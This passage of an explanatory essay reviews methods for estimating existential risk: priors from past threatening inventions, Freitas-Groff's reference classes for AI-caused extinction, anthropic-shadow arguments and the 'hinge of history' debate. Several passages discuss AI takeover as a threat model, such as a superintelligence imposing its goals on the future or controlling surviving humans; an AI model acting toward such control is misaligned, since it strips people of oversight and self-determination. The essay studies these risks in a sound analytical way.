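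A forecaster can avoid choosing a prior by asking how high the risk could be before ten survivals would be very surprising. If the risk were 37% each time, humanity would have had only a 1% chance of surviving all ten, since (1 − 0.37)¹⁰ ≈ 0.01. The forecaster would still need a prior to say there is a 99% chance that the risk is below 37%.

| Threatening inventions survived | Jeffreys estimate | Laplace estimate | Risk at which this many survivals had a 1% chance |
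|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 33% | 99% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 20% | 78% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 8.3% | 37% |
| 91 | 0.5% | 1.1% | 4.9% |

The choice of n matters more than the choice of prior. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, called the first atomic explosion the first man-made risk of this kind. If n counts only nuclear weapons, the Jeffreys estimate is 25%, and adding engineered pathogens and fossil fuels lowers it to 12.5%. Nuclear weapons could still cause a disaster, so counting them as a completed trial makes the record look safer than it is.

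### Freitas-Groff's reference classes

The example of ten inventions matches a count in Freitas-Groff's 2023 study of the danger from AI that surpasses humans. Freitas-Groff knew of no earlier attempt to collect reference classes for this risk. For the class of earlier inventions, Freitas-Groff took Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and kept those that someone could have feared would cause something like extinction. Grouping similar inventions left about ten categories, which gives an estimate of 4.5%. Counting every invention separately gives 0.5%, which corresponds to about 91 inventions. A third method used the share of today's emerging technologies that look dangerous to estimate how many past technologies would have looked dangerous. It gives 5.9%, which corresponds to seven to eight inventions.

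Those figures cover the first ten years after an invention. The table shows the study's results for fifty years, along with a second measure, the share of the world's resources that AI might come to control.

| Reference class | Chance of extinction, lowest to highest | Weighted average | Average share of resources controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | 6% |
| Earlier inventions | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% | 14% (chance of transforming the world) |
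| Product defects | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% | Not estimated |
| AI systems up to 2023 | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% | 31% |
| Known extinction threats | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% | Not estimated |
| Governments and corporations | Not estimated | Not estimated | 20% |

The species class has the highest average, and its estimates depend heavily on the denominator. About half of all species of large animals, and 67% of the genera (groups of related species), died out after humans reached them. But as far as Freitas-Groff knows, no other great ape has driven another species extinct. Dividing the half by the eight living species of great ape gives about 6%, and by 450 species of primate, 0.1%. The class also includes mammals that people brought to islands. Each new mammal predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while new plant-eaters had no effect.

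The known threats include asteroids, exploding stars and biological attacks, all of which look very unlikely to kill everyone. Freitas-Groff expects this class to understate the danger from AI, because an AI system might pursue goals, unlike an asteroid. The product figures range from 58.5%, the share of car models that their makers recalled within fifty years, to an assumed one in five billion chance of dying from a defect in meat. It is hard to say what kind of car defect would be comparable to the end of the world.

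For existing AI systems, the study fitted curves to the death counts in a database of AI incidents and extended them to eight billion deaths, roughly the whole human population. The database had at most a few dozen fatal incidents, and none of the curves passed a test of fit. The study also used a class made up of governments and corporations, which it treated as agents more capable than any one person. This class gives some indication of how much such agents tend to control, but it can't be used to estimate the chance of extinction.

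Estimates of the prior for extinction by 2070 range from one in 10,000 to one in six. Their arithmetic mean, which the highest estimates dominate, is about 4%, while their geometric mean, which gives the low ones much more influence, is about 0.03%. The estimates for AI's share of resources are far higher, ranging from 5% to 60%. The gap surprised Freitas-Groff, but it arises because several past inventions transformed the world and none caused human extinction. A future in which AI permanently controlled the surviving humans would not count as extinction, so the total risk of a lasting catastrophe should lie between the two measures.

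Freitas-Groff calls the study rough and acknowledges its weaknesses. Deciding which inventions would have looked threatening is subjective. The estimate from inventions depends heavily on the prior, and is probably too high because it starts at 50% and leaves out all other evidence, including how long humans have already survived. Some of the arithmetic also looks wrong. The average given for AI's share of the economy is 31%, but the range it summarizes starts at 34%.

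The individual percentages are therefore of little use, but the pattern across them is more useful. Only one comparison, with the large animals that humans wiped out, puts the chance of extinction above 50%, while several others put it at a few percent. Someone who thinks extinction is almost certain, or who dismisses the risk as one in a billion, needs evidence about AI itself, because these comparisons support neither view.

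### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of gray. Nobody has yet pulled out a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The balls can't be put back, because nobody knows how to un-invent something.

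Bostrom's main example is a world where nuclear weapons are easy to make. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he couldn't know how hard a bomb would be to build. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only a large industrial effort can produce. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, any angry person could have destroyed a city, and governments would have had to try to eliminate glass to protect their cities.

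Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, it is the hypothesis that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless policing and global governance become much stronger. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

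The Jeffreys calculation treats invention in the same way, with every draw carrying the same unknown risk. After ten safe draws, it gives a 29% chance that at least one of the next ten is fatal, and the chance of a fatal draw approaches certainty as more future draws are included. This is because the Jeffreys and Laplace priors both give no weight to the possibility that p is exactly zero, so they implicitly assume that the urn contains black balls.

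A forecaster who doubts that any invention can cause extinction can include that doubt in the prior. Suppose they give a 50% chance that none can, and otherwise use the Jeffreys prior. Surviving ten threatening inventions is certain if none can cause extinction, and has an 18% chance under the Jeffreys prior. Ten survivals therefore raise the probability that no invention can cause extinction from 50% to 85%. The chance that the next threatening invention causes extinction is then 0.7%, compared with 4.5% under the Jeffreys prior alone. Both calculations use the same record, so the sixfold difference comes entirely from the prior.

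The urn is also a simplification, as Bostrom acknowledges. People choose which technologies to look for, so the next ball is not a random draw. Whether a ball is black also depends, by Bostrom's definition, partly on how well the world can govern itself when the ball is drawn. The same invention might ruin a world with weak governments even if a well-policed world could manage it.

### Does survival count as evidence?

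Bostrom explains the absence of black balls so far by saying, "We have just been lucky." If he is right, the record may be much less reassuring than the formulas suggest. People who examine the past will always find that they survived it, and the resulting distortion is called observation selection.

A comparison of two possible worlds shows how much this could matter. In one, each threatening invention has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and in the other it has a 50% chance. The chance of surviving ten inventions is 0.99¹⁰, or 90%, in the first world and 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, in the second. If survival counts as ordinary evidence, it favors the low risk by about 926 to 1. If it doesn't count, because nobody could have observed anything else, the forecaster learns nothing from it. Someone who began with even odds between the two worlds would put the risk from the next invention at about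 1% if survival counts as evidence and 25.5% if it doesn't.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that this effect makes scientists systematically underestimate the risk of natural disasters that would have prevented anyone from being here to count them. Scientists estimate the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars from how often they struck in the past, and that record leaves out the "anthropic shadow", the set of past disasters that nobody could have lived to discover.

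Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, had already set out the calculation. Let P be the chance that a huge eruption occurs in some period, and let Q be the chance that humanity survives one. Given that humanity is alive at the end of the period, the chance that an eruption took place is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, the answer is 1/11, or about 9%. If an eruption occurs on 1,000 of 2,000 Earth-like planets and kills everyone on 900 of them, 1,100 planets remain inhabited, and only 100 of those have an eruption in their past. The true risk of 50% is 5.5 times the frequency that the survivors find. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues concluded that we can have no confidence in estimates based on history for events that would certainly kill everyone.

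### What the replies leave standing

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) accepts this arithmetic but argues that it addresses the wrong problem. It shows what survivors will find in their records if the risk is known to be 50%, but real survivors have the records and need to estimate the risk. Their survival is also evidence against a high risk, which would have made it unlikely.

For example, suppose the people on one planet have lived through eleven periods and find traces of a single eruption. They know that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption, and want to compare an eruption risk of 1/11 per period with a risk of 1/2. Surviving all eleven periods favors the lower risk by about 281 to 1. Given that they survived, finding one eruption favors the higher risk by about 4 to 1, which is the anthropic shadow that Ćirković and colleagues described. Together, the two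 pieces of evidence favor the lower risk by about 72 to 1. Someone who ignored survival and only compared how likely one eruption in eleven periods is under each risk would get exactly the same ratio, so the shadow has no effect on the result.

The argument depends on treating survival as evidence rather than as a given. Thomas defends this with two imaginary people, Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where there are no eruptions. Jill could have discovered that everyone on Earth had died, so she can clearly treat Earth's survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack could not have made that discovery. But he and Jill know the same facts about Earth's history, except that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Thomas sees no reason to treat that difference as evidence about volcanoes.

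Defenders of the shadow can reply that Jack resembles someone in a badly chosen sample. Thomas discusses a researcher who finds ten 100-year-olds who follow a Mediterranean diet. Their long lives are no evidence for the diet, because the researcher looked only for people who had already reached 100. If the researcher had picked them at random when they were young, their survival would be good evidence. The two sides disagree about which case human history resembles. Nobody chose humanity from a group of species because it had survived, which favors Thomas.

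A harder problem is that the number of people who ever live depends on whether a disaster happens. Some philosophers think we should reason as if we did not yet know which person we were, and on some versions of that view the usual link between known chances and reasonable beliefs breaks down. Thomas would keep the link in ordinary situations and adjust the theory of stranger ones to fit, but admits that this step is controversial. If it is right, the 926 to 1 ratio for inventions is unchanged.

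A forecaster who isn't convinced can still learn a lot from survival. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) tested how much selection could distort a real estimate. Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a constant yearly chance μ of ending the species, the chance of lasting t years would be e^(−μt). A yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 would make 200,000 years of survival about a million times less likely than a negligible risk would, and a risk of 1 in 87,000 would make it about ten times less likely.

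Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then assumed that a species needs time to produce scientists who can study its past, and counted only histories in which such scientists appear. In their simplest model, they appear after a single event that is equally likely in any year. However unlikely that event was made, the upper limits on the extinction rate less than doubled. To see why, suppose species like ours usually die out within about 1,000 years but take a million years, on average, to develop science. Almost all of them die out first, and the few that develop science do so unusually early, so their scientists find a history of only about 1,000 years. Scientists who find a history of 200,000 years can therefore still rule out a very high risk.

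This defense fails if science always takes the same time to develop. If it took exactly 195,000 years, every scientist would find at least that many years of past survival, whatever the risk had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider a fixed time implausible. Some people in Africa were already making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behavior became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Thomas argues that survival would be full evidence even if the time were fixed, because the species would still have lived through 195,000 safe years.

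The same reasoning applies to inventions. Suppose many civilizations face the same series of threatening inventions, and equally many people live in each surviving civilization between one invention and the next. Of everyone who lives before the eleventh invention, about one in 12 lives after the tenth if each invention has a 1% risk of destroying a civilization, but only about one in 2,000 does if the risk is 50%. People should therefore be surprised to find ten inventions behind them if the risk is high, even if they take their own existence for granted. Finding themselves there favors the low risk by about 177 to 1. If people who live after later inventions count as well, the ratio falls to about 19 to 1, because a low risk also allows many later generations. Survival would provide no evidence only if nobody could ask about the risk until after the tenth invention, but people were already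 asking about it in 1945, when the first atomic bombs were built.

An earlier paper, *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005), tried to avoid the selection effect altogether. It considered cosmic disasters that would destroy every planet in a region of space. If these were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster struck. Earth formed rather late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang. From this, Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 95% confidence that such disasters happen less than once every 2.5 billion years. Thomas calculates that counting survival as evidence would give a limit of once every 4.5 billion years. Such disasters are extremely rare under either method, and the philosophical dispute changes the limit less than twofold.

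Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, accepts the anthropic shadow but thinks its effect is limited. In the most plausible cases, it shortens the time Earth will remain habitable by a factor of ten to a hundred, which still leaves millions of years. Turchin worries more about what he calls anthropic fragility. If people exist only because Earth was lucky, a natural catastrophe may be long overdue, and a surprisingly small human action could set it off. This conclusion fails if Thomas is right that survival is good evidence of safety. But a weaker version holds even without the shadow, because Earth's long history shows only that it can withstand what has already happened to it, and new technologies may affect it in ways that nothing has before.

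Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also say that their limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined throughout human history, and offer no guarantee about nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or AI. The relevant record for those is a handful of inventions over less than a century, and the fact that humans have survived volcanoes for 200,000 years adds almost nothing to it.

### Using disasters that leave people alive

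A forecaster can avoid much of this dispute by looking for evidence that would exist whether or not humanity had been lucky. Ćirković suggests studying other planetary systems. The star Tau Ceti, for example, seems to have about ten times as much comet and asteroid material around it as the Sun does, so any planets there may be hit far more often. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared their limits with the fossil record of other species. A typical mammal species has at most about a two in a million chance of dying out in a given year, and *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species, lasted over 1.7 million years. Neither record is evidence that modern humans have survived against enormous odds.

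The nearest equivalent for inventions is the record of single societies, since outsiders survive to describe what happened. Bostrom knows of no civilization that clearly destroyed itself with its own inventions. The closest cases are small populations such as the people of Easter Island, who by one account cut down their forests and then suffered a collapse. Inventions from elsewhere have done far more damage, as when European ships reached the Americas and Australia. This evidence helps us judge how often technology ruins a society, but unlike the whole world, a single society has neighbors who can learn from its failure or take in its survivors.

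The best evidence comes from disasters that kill many people but leave most alive. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving a type of disaster, then by Ćirković's formula the past record understates its frequency by a factor of at most 1.11, compared with 5.5 in the eruption example. A forecaster can therefore estimate the chance of a survivable disaster first, then estimate how often one would lead to extinction.

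The first step could be to estimate the chance of a disaster that kills 15% of the world's population, which is Bostrom's threshold. If none of ten threatening inventions has caused a disaster that large, the Jeffreys estimate for the next one is again 4.5%. If one in ten such disasters would go on to kill everyone, which is purely a guess, the chance of extinction is about 0.5%. The 4.5% depends heavily on how borderline cases are counted. By some estimates, the diseases and violence that followed European ships to the Americas killed around a tenth of the world's people. Counting that as one disaster in ten inventions raises the Jeffreys estimate to 1.5/11, or 13.6%, and triples the estimated chance of extinction.

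When many small disasters have happened, a forecaster can instead extend their pattern to larger ones. Freitas-Groff's figures for biological attacks use this method and assume a power law, in which every tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack a fixed number of times rarer. Going from 8,000 deaths to eight billion takes six tenfold steps. If each step makes an attack three times rarer, attacks of the larger size are 729 times rarer than those of the smaller size, and if each makes it ten times rarer, they are a million times rarer. A forecaster can't reliably tell these patterns apart from a short list of small attacks, so the estimate needs a wide range.

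This method also requires the technology to fail on a small scale before it fails on a large one. Cars, drugs and power stations fail this way, and their makers learn from the accidents. The physicists at Los Alamos had to rely on calculation to judge whether the first atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, because if it could, there would have been no smaller fires to count beforehand.

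## Judging whether the present is early or decisive

Base rates from past centuries are a good guide to this century only if this century is fairly ordinary. The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought it was extraordinary. In 1984 he wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." At Oxford in 2015 he argued that if the observable universe contains no other intelligent life, this may be the most critical period in the history of the universe, because people could either found a civilization that fills the galaxy for billions of years or destroy the chance of one.

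Parfit hardly argued for this claim in print. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) describes two views that could support it. The first is that humanity is passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called the time of perils. On this view, nuclear weapons, and perhaps soon engineered diseases, let people destroy themselves before they have learned to control such power. Within a few centuries, they will either have learned to control it or have spread to other planets, so that no single disaster could reach them all.

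This view requires the danger to be temporary. If the risk of extinction is 10% in every century, humanity would survive about nine more centuries on average, and removing this century's risk entirely would add only one. If instead the risk is 10% this century and zero afterwards, and Earth stays habitable for another ten million centuries, removing the risk would add a million centuries on average. People must also be able to reduce the danger, since otherwise knowing about it gives them no reason to act.

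The second view is that lock-in is approaching. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that the first superintelligent AI might gain enough power to impose its goals, or those of whoever controls it, on the whole future. The idea of a single dominant age is older than AI research. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the writer C. S. Lewis imagined a generation in the hundredth century AD that would shape all its descendants.

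### How much good a person can do at a given time

MacAskill uses a narrower measure than importance, the influentialness of a time, which is the expected good that a unit of resources does if someone spends it directly then rather than investing it. Influentialness differs from leverage because it depends on what people know. A hunter-gatherer whose choice decided the fate of the species, but who could not have known it, lived at a time of great leverage and little influentialness. Influentialness also depends on how many other people are spending resources. The twentieth century probably mattered more than the seventeenth, but about five times as many people were alive, so each may have had less effect.

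MacAskill chose this measure because he wanted to know whether people who care about the distant future should spend their money now or save it. At a real return of 5% a year, savings grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If the return is one percentage point higher than economic growth, their share of the world economy also grows about sevenfold over that time. Spending now is justified only if today's opportunities are good enough to outweigh those gains.

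MacAskill tests the claim that we are among the most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live. For the calculations, "among the most influential" can mean among the top million.

### A random person among all who will ever live

MacAskill's first argument starts with a rule that Bostrom named the self-sampling assumption. Under this rule, before looking at the evidence, a person should reason as if they were equally likely to be any of the people who ever live. By the same reasoning, since Scotland has about 5.4 million people, a Scot's prior probability of being among its 100 funniest should be about 100 in 5.4 million.

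The more people who will ever live, the lower the prior probability that any one of them is among the million most influential. If Earth stays habitable for a billion years with only a billion people per century, ten thousand trillion people will live in the future. If people also settle 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, the total is about a trillion trillion, and the prior probability is 1 in 10¹⁸. Even with just a hundred trillion people, it is 1 in 100 million.

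Raising that last figure to a posterior of 1 in 10 means moving from odds of about 1 to 100 million to odds of 1 to 9. By Bayes' rule, this takes a likelihood ratio of

(1/9) / (1/99,999,999) ≈ 11 million

MacAskill rounds this to ten million. A randomized trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a ratio of about 3, and statisticians regard 100 as decisive. MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about AI or extinction deserve about three million times the weight of a trial. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply, and fifteen such trials would have a combined ratio of about 14 million if they were independent. But the arguments that AI will be decisive share many assumptions, so together they count for far fewer than fifteen trials.

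A claim with a low prior can still be easy to believe. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet we believe it when we see it. If the cards come out in perfect order, however, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the claim that we live at the hinge of history is more like the perfect order, because it has a plausible alternative explanation, that people overrate their own time. His example is Li Si, who urged the king of Qin to conquer the rest of China because "This is the one moment in ten thousand ages." Li Si was partly right. The Qin dynasty fell about fifteen years after the conquest, but China had emperors until 1912.

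An earlier version of the paper, MacAskill's *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), puts a rough number on this tendency. It assumes that one century in the past hundred would have looked decisive to the people living in it, which MacAskill thinks is conservative given the births of Christianity and Islam, the Industrial Revolution and two world wars. If a decisive century would certainly look decisive, then looking decisive multiplies the odds that a century is decisive by at most 100. That raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to only 1 in 1,000. MacAskill put his own posterior between 0.1% and 1%, and described the range as made-up and unstable.

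In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) objects that MacAskill tested the wrong claim. MacAskill's version assumes that humanity will have an enormous future, and if we knew this, we would have no reason to worry about extinction. But Parfit thought the present was decisive because humanity's survival was in doubt. Mogensen suggests assuming only that the *expected* number of future people is enormous, which allows for a real chance of extinction soon.

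This change has a large effect on the prior. Let N be the number of people, in millions, who live from now on. The prior for being among the top million is the average of 1/N, which can be far higher than 1 divided by the average of N. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, and otherwise a trillion trillion people will follow:

0.1 × 1/7,700 + 0.9 × 1/10¹⁸ ≈ 1/77,000

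That is 13 orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's 1 in 10¹⁸. But nearly all of that probability comes from the case in which we are the last generation and have few rivals for influence. If humanity survives to fill the galaxy, the prior is still 1 in 10¹⁸. Mogensen has shown that MacAskill's argument can't rule out a dangerous century, but not that a random person is likely to be one of the few who decide a long future.

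### Ord's alternative prior

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies the risk of human extinction, rejected the random-person prior in the discussion below MacAskill's 2019 post. Extinction or permanent lock-in would rule out any later decisive events. Ord therefore thinks the prior should be lower for later centuries instead of the same for all of them.

He used Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior, the same methods used to make the estimates for inventions that have never caused extinction. Humans have lived for about 2,000 centuries without such an event, so the chance for the next century is 1 in 2,002 by Laplace's rule and 1 in 4,002 with the Jeffreys prior. But Ord prefers to count lives instead of years. He estimates that about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the next century counts as about a twentieth of human history, and the two estimates rise to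 about 5% and 2.5%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio between two and five would then be enough to raise them to 10%.

MacAskill replied that Ord had estimated the chance of a decisive event this century, whereas MacAskill was asking whether people alive today are among the most influential ever. Laplace's rule gives absurd answers to questions like the second. The first person would have to be 50% confident of being the strongest person ever, even after learning that billions would follow. If only three people ever lived, the rule would give them chances of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12 of being the strongest. These add up to 3/4, but they should add up to 1 because one of the three must be the strongest. The rule's answer also depends on whether we start counting at the first computers, the first humans or the first mammals.

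Ord agreed that he would not use the rule for strength. But he objected that anyone who accepts MacAskill's prior must be almost certain, before looking at any evidence, that neither extinction nor lock-in will happen in the next century. He also admitted a weakness in his own prior. Laplace's rule, applied century by century, gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that humanity would have got this far without a decisive event.

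Someone unsure which prior to use could combine them, for example by giving a 10% weight to Ord's version, counted by lives, and 90% to a uniform prior of 1 in 100,000. Under Ord's version, there is only about a 1 in 21 chance that nothing decisive would have happened yet, while under the uniform prior this is almost certain. Since nothing decisive has happened yet, the weight on Ord's version falls to about 0.5%. The combined chance of a decisive event this century is then about 1 in 4,000, which is low but 25 times the chance under the uniform prior alone.

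MacAskill's objections are convincing against claims that people alive today are among the most influential in history. Ord's are convincing for events that can happen only once, and a forecast of AI outcomes depends mainly on such events. AI could cause a catastrophe this century even if no one alive today is among the million most influential people in history.

### People already know that they are early

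Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued that MacAskill was surprised by the wrong thing. If humanity has a huge future, everyone alive today was born unusually early. Out of a hundred trillion people, the chance of being among the first 100 billion is 1 in 1,000. Out of a trillion trillion, it is 1 in ten trillion. Anyone who expects a future that long has already accepted this coincidence. Shlegeris supposed that about a tenth of the people born so far are alive now, which would make living in the most influential century only about ten times as surprising as being among the first 100 billion.

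There are also ordinary reasons to expect early times to be influential. A small population on one planet is easier to wipe out, and each member has a larger share of its resources. A species may invent the means to destroy itself before it invents reliable protection.

Despite this, Shlegeris still thinks it is strange for us to be so early, and he takes the strangeness as a reason to doubt that we are. The future may be short, or we may be living in a simulation that later people run to study their past. MacAskill also raised the simulation idea in 2019, but he preferred the explanation that some of the arguments for a decisive century are weak.

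Shlegeris also noticed that the prior undermines the case for saving. If money grows exponentially for centuries, the earliest savers would be some of the most influential people ever. The definition of influentialness avoids this result only because it leaves out investment. A forecaster who rejects extraordinary influence on principle should also reject it for savers.

### Will later people know better?

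MacAskill's second argument does not depend on a prior. He asks whether a well-educated European in 1600 should have spent money trying to improve the distant future or passed it on to us. Such a person typically believed that witches could summon storms and that werewolves lived in Belgium, knew nothing about the danger from asteroids, and considered slavery natural. MacAskill thinks that even someone in 1920 or 1970 would have done better to pass the money on. Scientists described nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and the ethics of future populations became a serious subject only after Parfit's 1984 book.

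If knowledge and opportunities keep growing, our descendants will be better placed than we are. Suppose we have a 60% chance of making the right decision and they have an 80% chance. Resources left for them to use would then do a third more good, even if they earned no interest.

One of several objections to this argument came from Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, who replied to the 2019 post that 1960 may have been a better time to act than today. Alan Turing and other pioneers had already discussed the possibility of machines more intelligent than people, and founding a neglected field usually achieves more than joining a crowded one. MacAskill conceded that he had been too quick to say nobody could have worked on these risks a few decades ago.

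Shulman also pointed out that later people may have nothing left to decide. If each year carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction or permanent lock-in, the chance that neither happens in 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. Any later generation would probably also be much larger, so each person would have a smaller share of the influence. MacAskill answered that living in a small population doesn't make people influential if they don't know what to do. If nobody can predictably affect the distant future until computers are as large as solar systems, the most influential people will live then, however many there are.

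Mogensen objects that MacAskill mostly compares the present with the past and says little about whether people in 1600 were more influential than people in 1400. So he is mainly claiming that we are unusual, which the random-person prior should make him doubt. The line between spending and investing is also unclear. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting more altruists as investment, but seems to count changing a society's values as spending.

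Even a clear upward trend in what spending achieves would not show that we should save. Suppose that a unit of resources does 1 unit of good in one century, 2 in the next and 4 in the one after, whether people spend it or invest it. Influentialness rises steadily, yet saving is never better than spending. A donor needs to know the difference between the good done by spending and the good done by investing, and MacAskill's history covers only spending.

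The assumption of moral progress is also weak. Snodin's *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* suggests that recent societies may seem morally better to us only because they think more like us. If values change without improving, money left to our descendants may pay for things we would oppose.

Knowledge will almost certainly keep growing, so MacAskill has a good reason to put off decisions that can wait. His argument is much weaker if a decisive event is close, because wiser descendants can't reverse a permanent outcome.

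### Growth that cannot last

MacAskill thinks that rapid growth is the best evidence that the present is unusual. He credits the argument to Robin Hanson, who made it in 2009. World output has recently grown by about 3.5% a year. Suppose it slows to 2% and continues at that rate for 10,000 years. Output would then double about every 35 years, or 286 times in all, and grow by a factor of

1.02¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁸⁶

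The Milky Way has roughly 10⁶⁷ atoms, so each one would have to support about 10¹⁹ (ten million trillion) times today's entire world output.

The conclusion holds at other growth rates, though the date changes. Output would reach one present-day world economy per atom after about 4,500 years of growth at 3.5%, 7,800 years at 2%, or 15,500 years at 1%. Output measures what people value, not how much material they use, and the American economy grew by about 50% over two recent decades without using more energy. But it is very hard to believe that efficiency could improve enough for each atom to support as much output as today's world economy.

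If humanity lasts for ten million centuries, growth of even 1% a year must end within the first 200 or so. This makes the coming millennia very special, but not this century in particular. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the most influential century falls in a period of rapid growth, and that this period lasts for another hundred centuries. If each of those centuries is equally likely to be the most influential, this one has a 0.1% chance. That is 10,000 times higher than 1 in ten million, but still small.

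Counting doublings instead of years gives this century a somewhat larger share. Growing from today's output to one world economy per atom takes about 223 doublings. A century of 3.5% annual growth contains five doublings, or 2.2% of the total, which raises the 0.1% to about 0.2%. One commenter on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* thought growth could well become ten times faster, as it has several times before, and that output could then grow a billionfold in a hundred years. That would be about 30 doublings, or 13% of the total. So the growth argument singles out this century only if growth is about to speed up greatly.

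Growth can also make people less influential. MacAskill points out that long-term projects are easier to plan in a stable world, and someone who can't predict the next thirty years will struggle to fund a project whose benefits are three hundred years away.

Living on a single planet also does not set this century apart, because humanity may stay on Earth for tens of thousands of years. In his 2015 talk, Parfit said that humanity would be safer from asteroids and other dangers once it had spread through space. MacAskill replies that the yearly chance of a large asteroid strike is only about 1 in 100 million, and that another planet would offer little protection against a hostile superintelligence. People today have unusual influence over one another because they live close together, whereas a message to the nearest star would take four years. But they could keep much of that influence after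 settling the solar system, since light takes only about an hour to cross the asteroid belt.

### Karnofsky's case for this century

A much higher estimate comes from Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, gave a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century. The low end follows from three estimates. He gave a two-thirds chance that by 2100 AI would automate the work that drives science and technology. If so, there was at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them would soon stop being the main force in the world. And if that happened, there was at least a 50% chance that whatever replaced them could build a stable civilization across the galaxy:

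2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6, or about 17%

Karnofsky says his biggest doubt used to be much like MacAskill's. If humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries and will last as long again, the prior probability that any one century is the decisive one is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilization lasts for billions of years, that probability is below 1 in ten million.

Karnofsky avoids the lowest of these figures by starting from the fact that we are early. Civilization is only about 10,000 years old, and people have already built computers and begun to explore the solar system. He thinks it reasonable to expect them to launch a galaxy-wide civilization within the next 1,000 centuries, or to give a 10% chance that they will do so within the next 100. Either assumption gives a single century a chance of about 1 in 1,000. To raise that to his own estimate of 15% to 30%, he needs evidence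 with a likelihood ratio of about 180 to 430.

That is a lot of evidence, but far less than ten million. His prior also applies only if humanity eventually fills the galaxy, which is uncertain. A forecaster who gives this a 10% chance should lower the prior to 1 in 10,000.

Someone deciding whether to save may need even less evidence, because nobody can reliably pass on money for millions of years. MacAskill accepts that it may be more useful to compare the present with the next thousand years or so. Snodin supposes that donors should spend during one 20-year period in those thousand years, which gives a prior of 1 in 50 that we are living in it now.

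| Who proposed it | What the prior is for | Prior | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | Being among the top million of a hundred trillion people | 1 in 100 million | 11 million |
| MacAskill in 2019 | Living in the most influential century | 1 in 100,000 | 11,000 |
| Mogensen | Being among the top million, with a 10% chance that this generation is the last | 1 in 77,000 | 8,600 |
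| Karnofsky | A galaxy-wide civilization starting this century | 1 in 1,000 | 111 |
| Snodin | Being in the best 20 years of the next 1,000 to spend | 1 in 50 | 5.4 |
| Ord, with the Jeffreys prior | A decisive event this century | 1 in 40 | 4.3 |
| Ord, with Laplace's rule | A decisive event this century | 1 in 20 | 2.1 |

Much of the disagreement in the table comes from differences between the questions. Someone could consistently think it quite possible that something decisive will happen this century (the first row) but very unlikely that they are among the million people with the most influence over it (the last row). An AI forecaster who uses any of these priors has to match it to the event being forecast.

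### How MacAskill changed his mind

By 2025 MacAskill had moved much closer to Karnofsky's view. He gave three reasons in an interview that year with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit.

The first was the track record of different ways of forecasting. Since the late 2010s, he had informally compared people who expected broad trends to continue with people who reasoned from the details of each case. He found that the second group had better predicted the spread of COVID-19 in early 2020, the arrival of vaccines, the growth of solar power and the progress of AI. This matters for his earlier argument, which relied on people being bad at judging the importance of their own time. But he kept no formal record, and he may have remembered the successes better than the failures. He also said that superforecasters, the people with the best results in forecasting tournaments, did not share many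 of his new views.

His second reason was better evidence about AI. Models were doing well on tests of machine-learning research, the skill they would need to speed up their own development. Researchers had also documented rapid growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. His third reason was that investment in AI was growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. Unlike the general argument from economic growth, this points to a particular decade.

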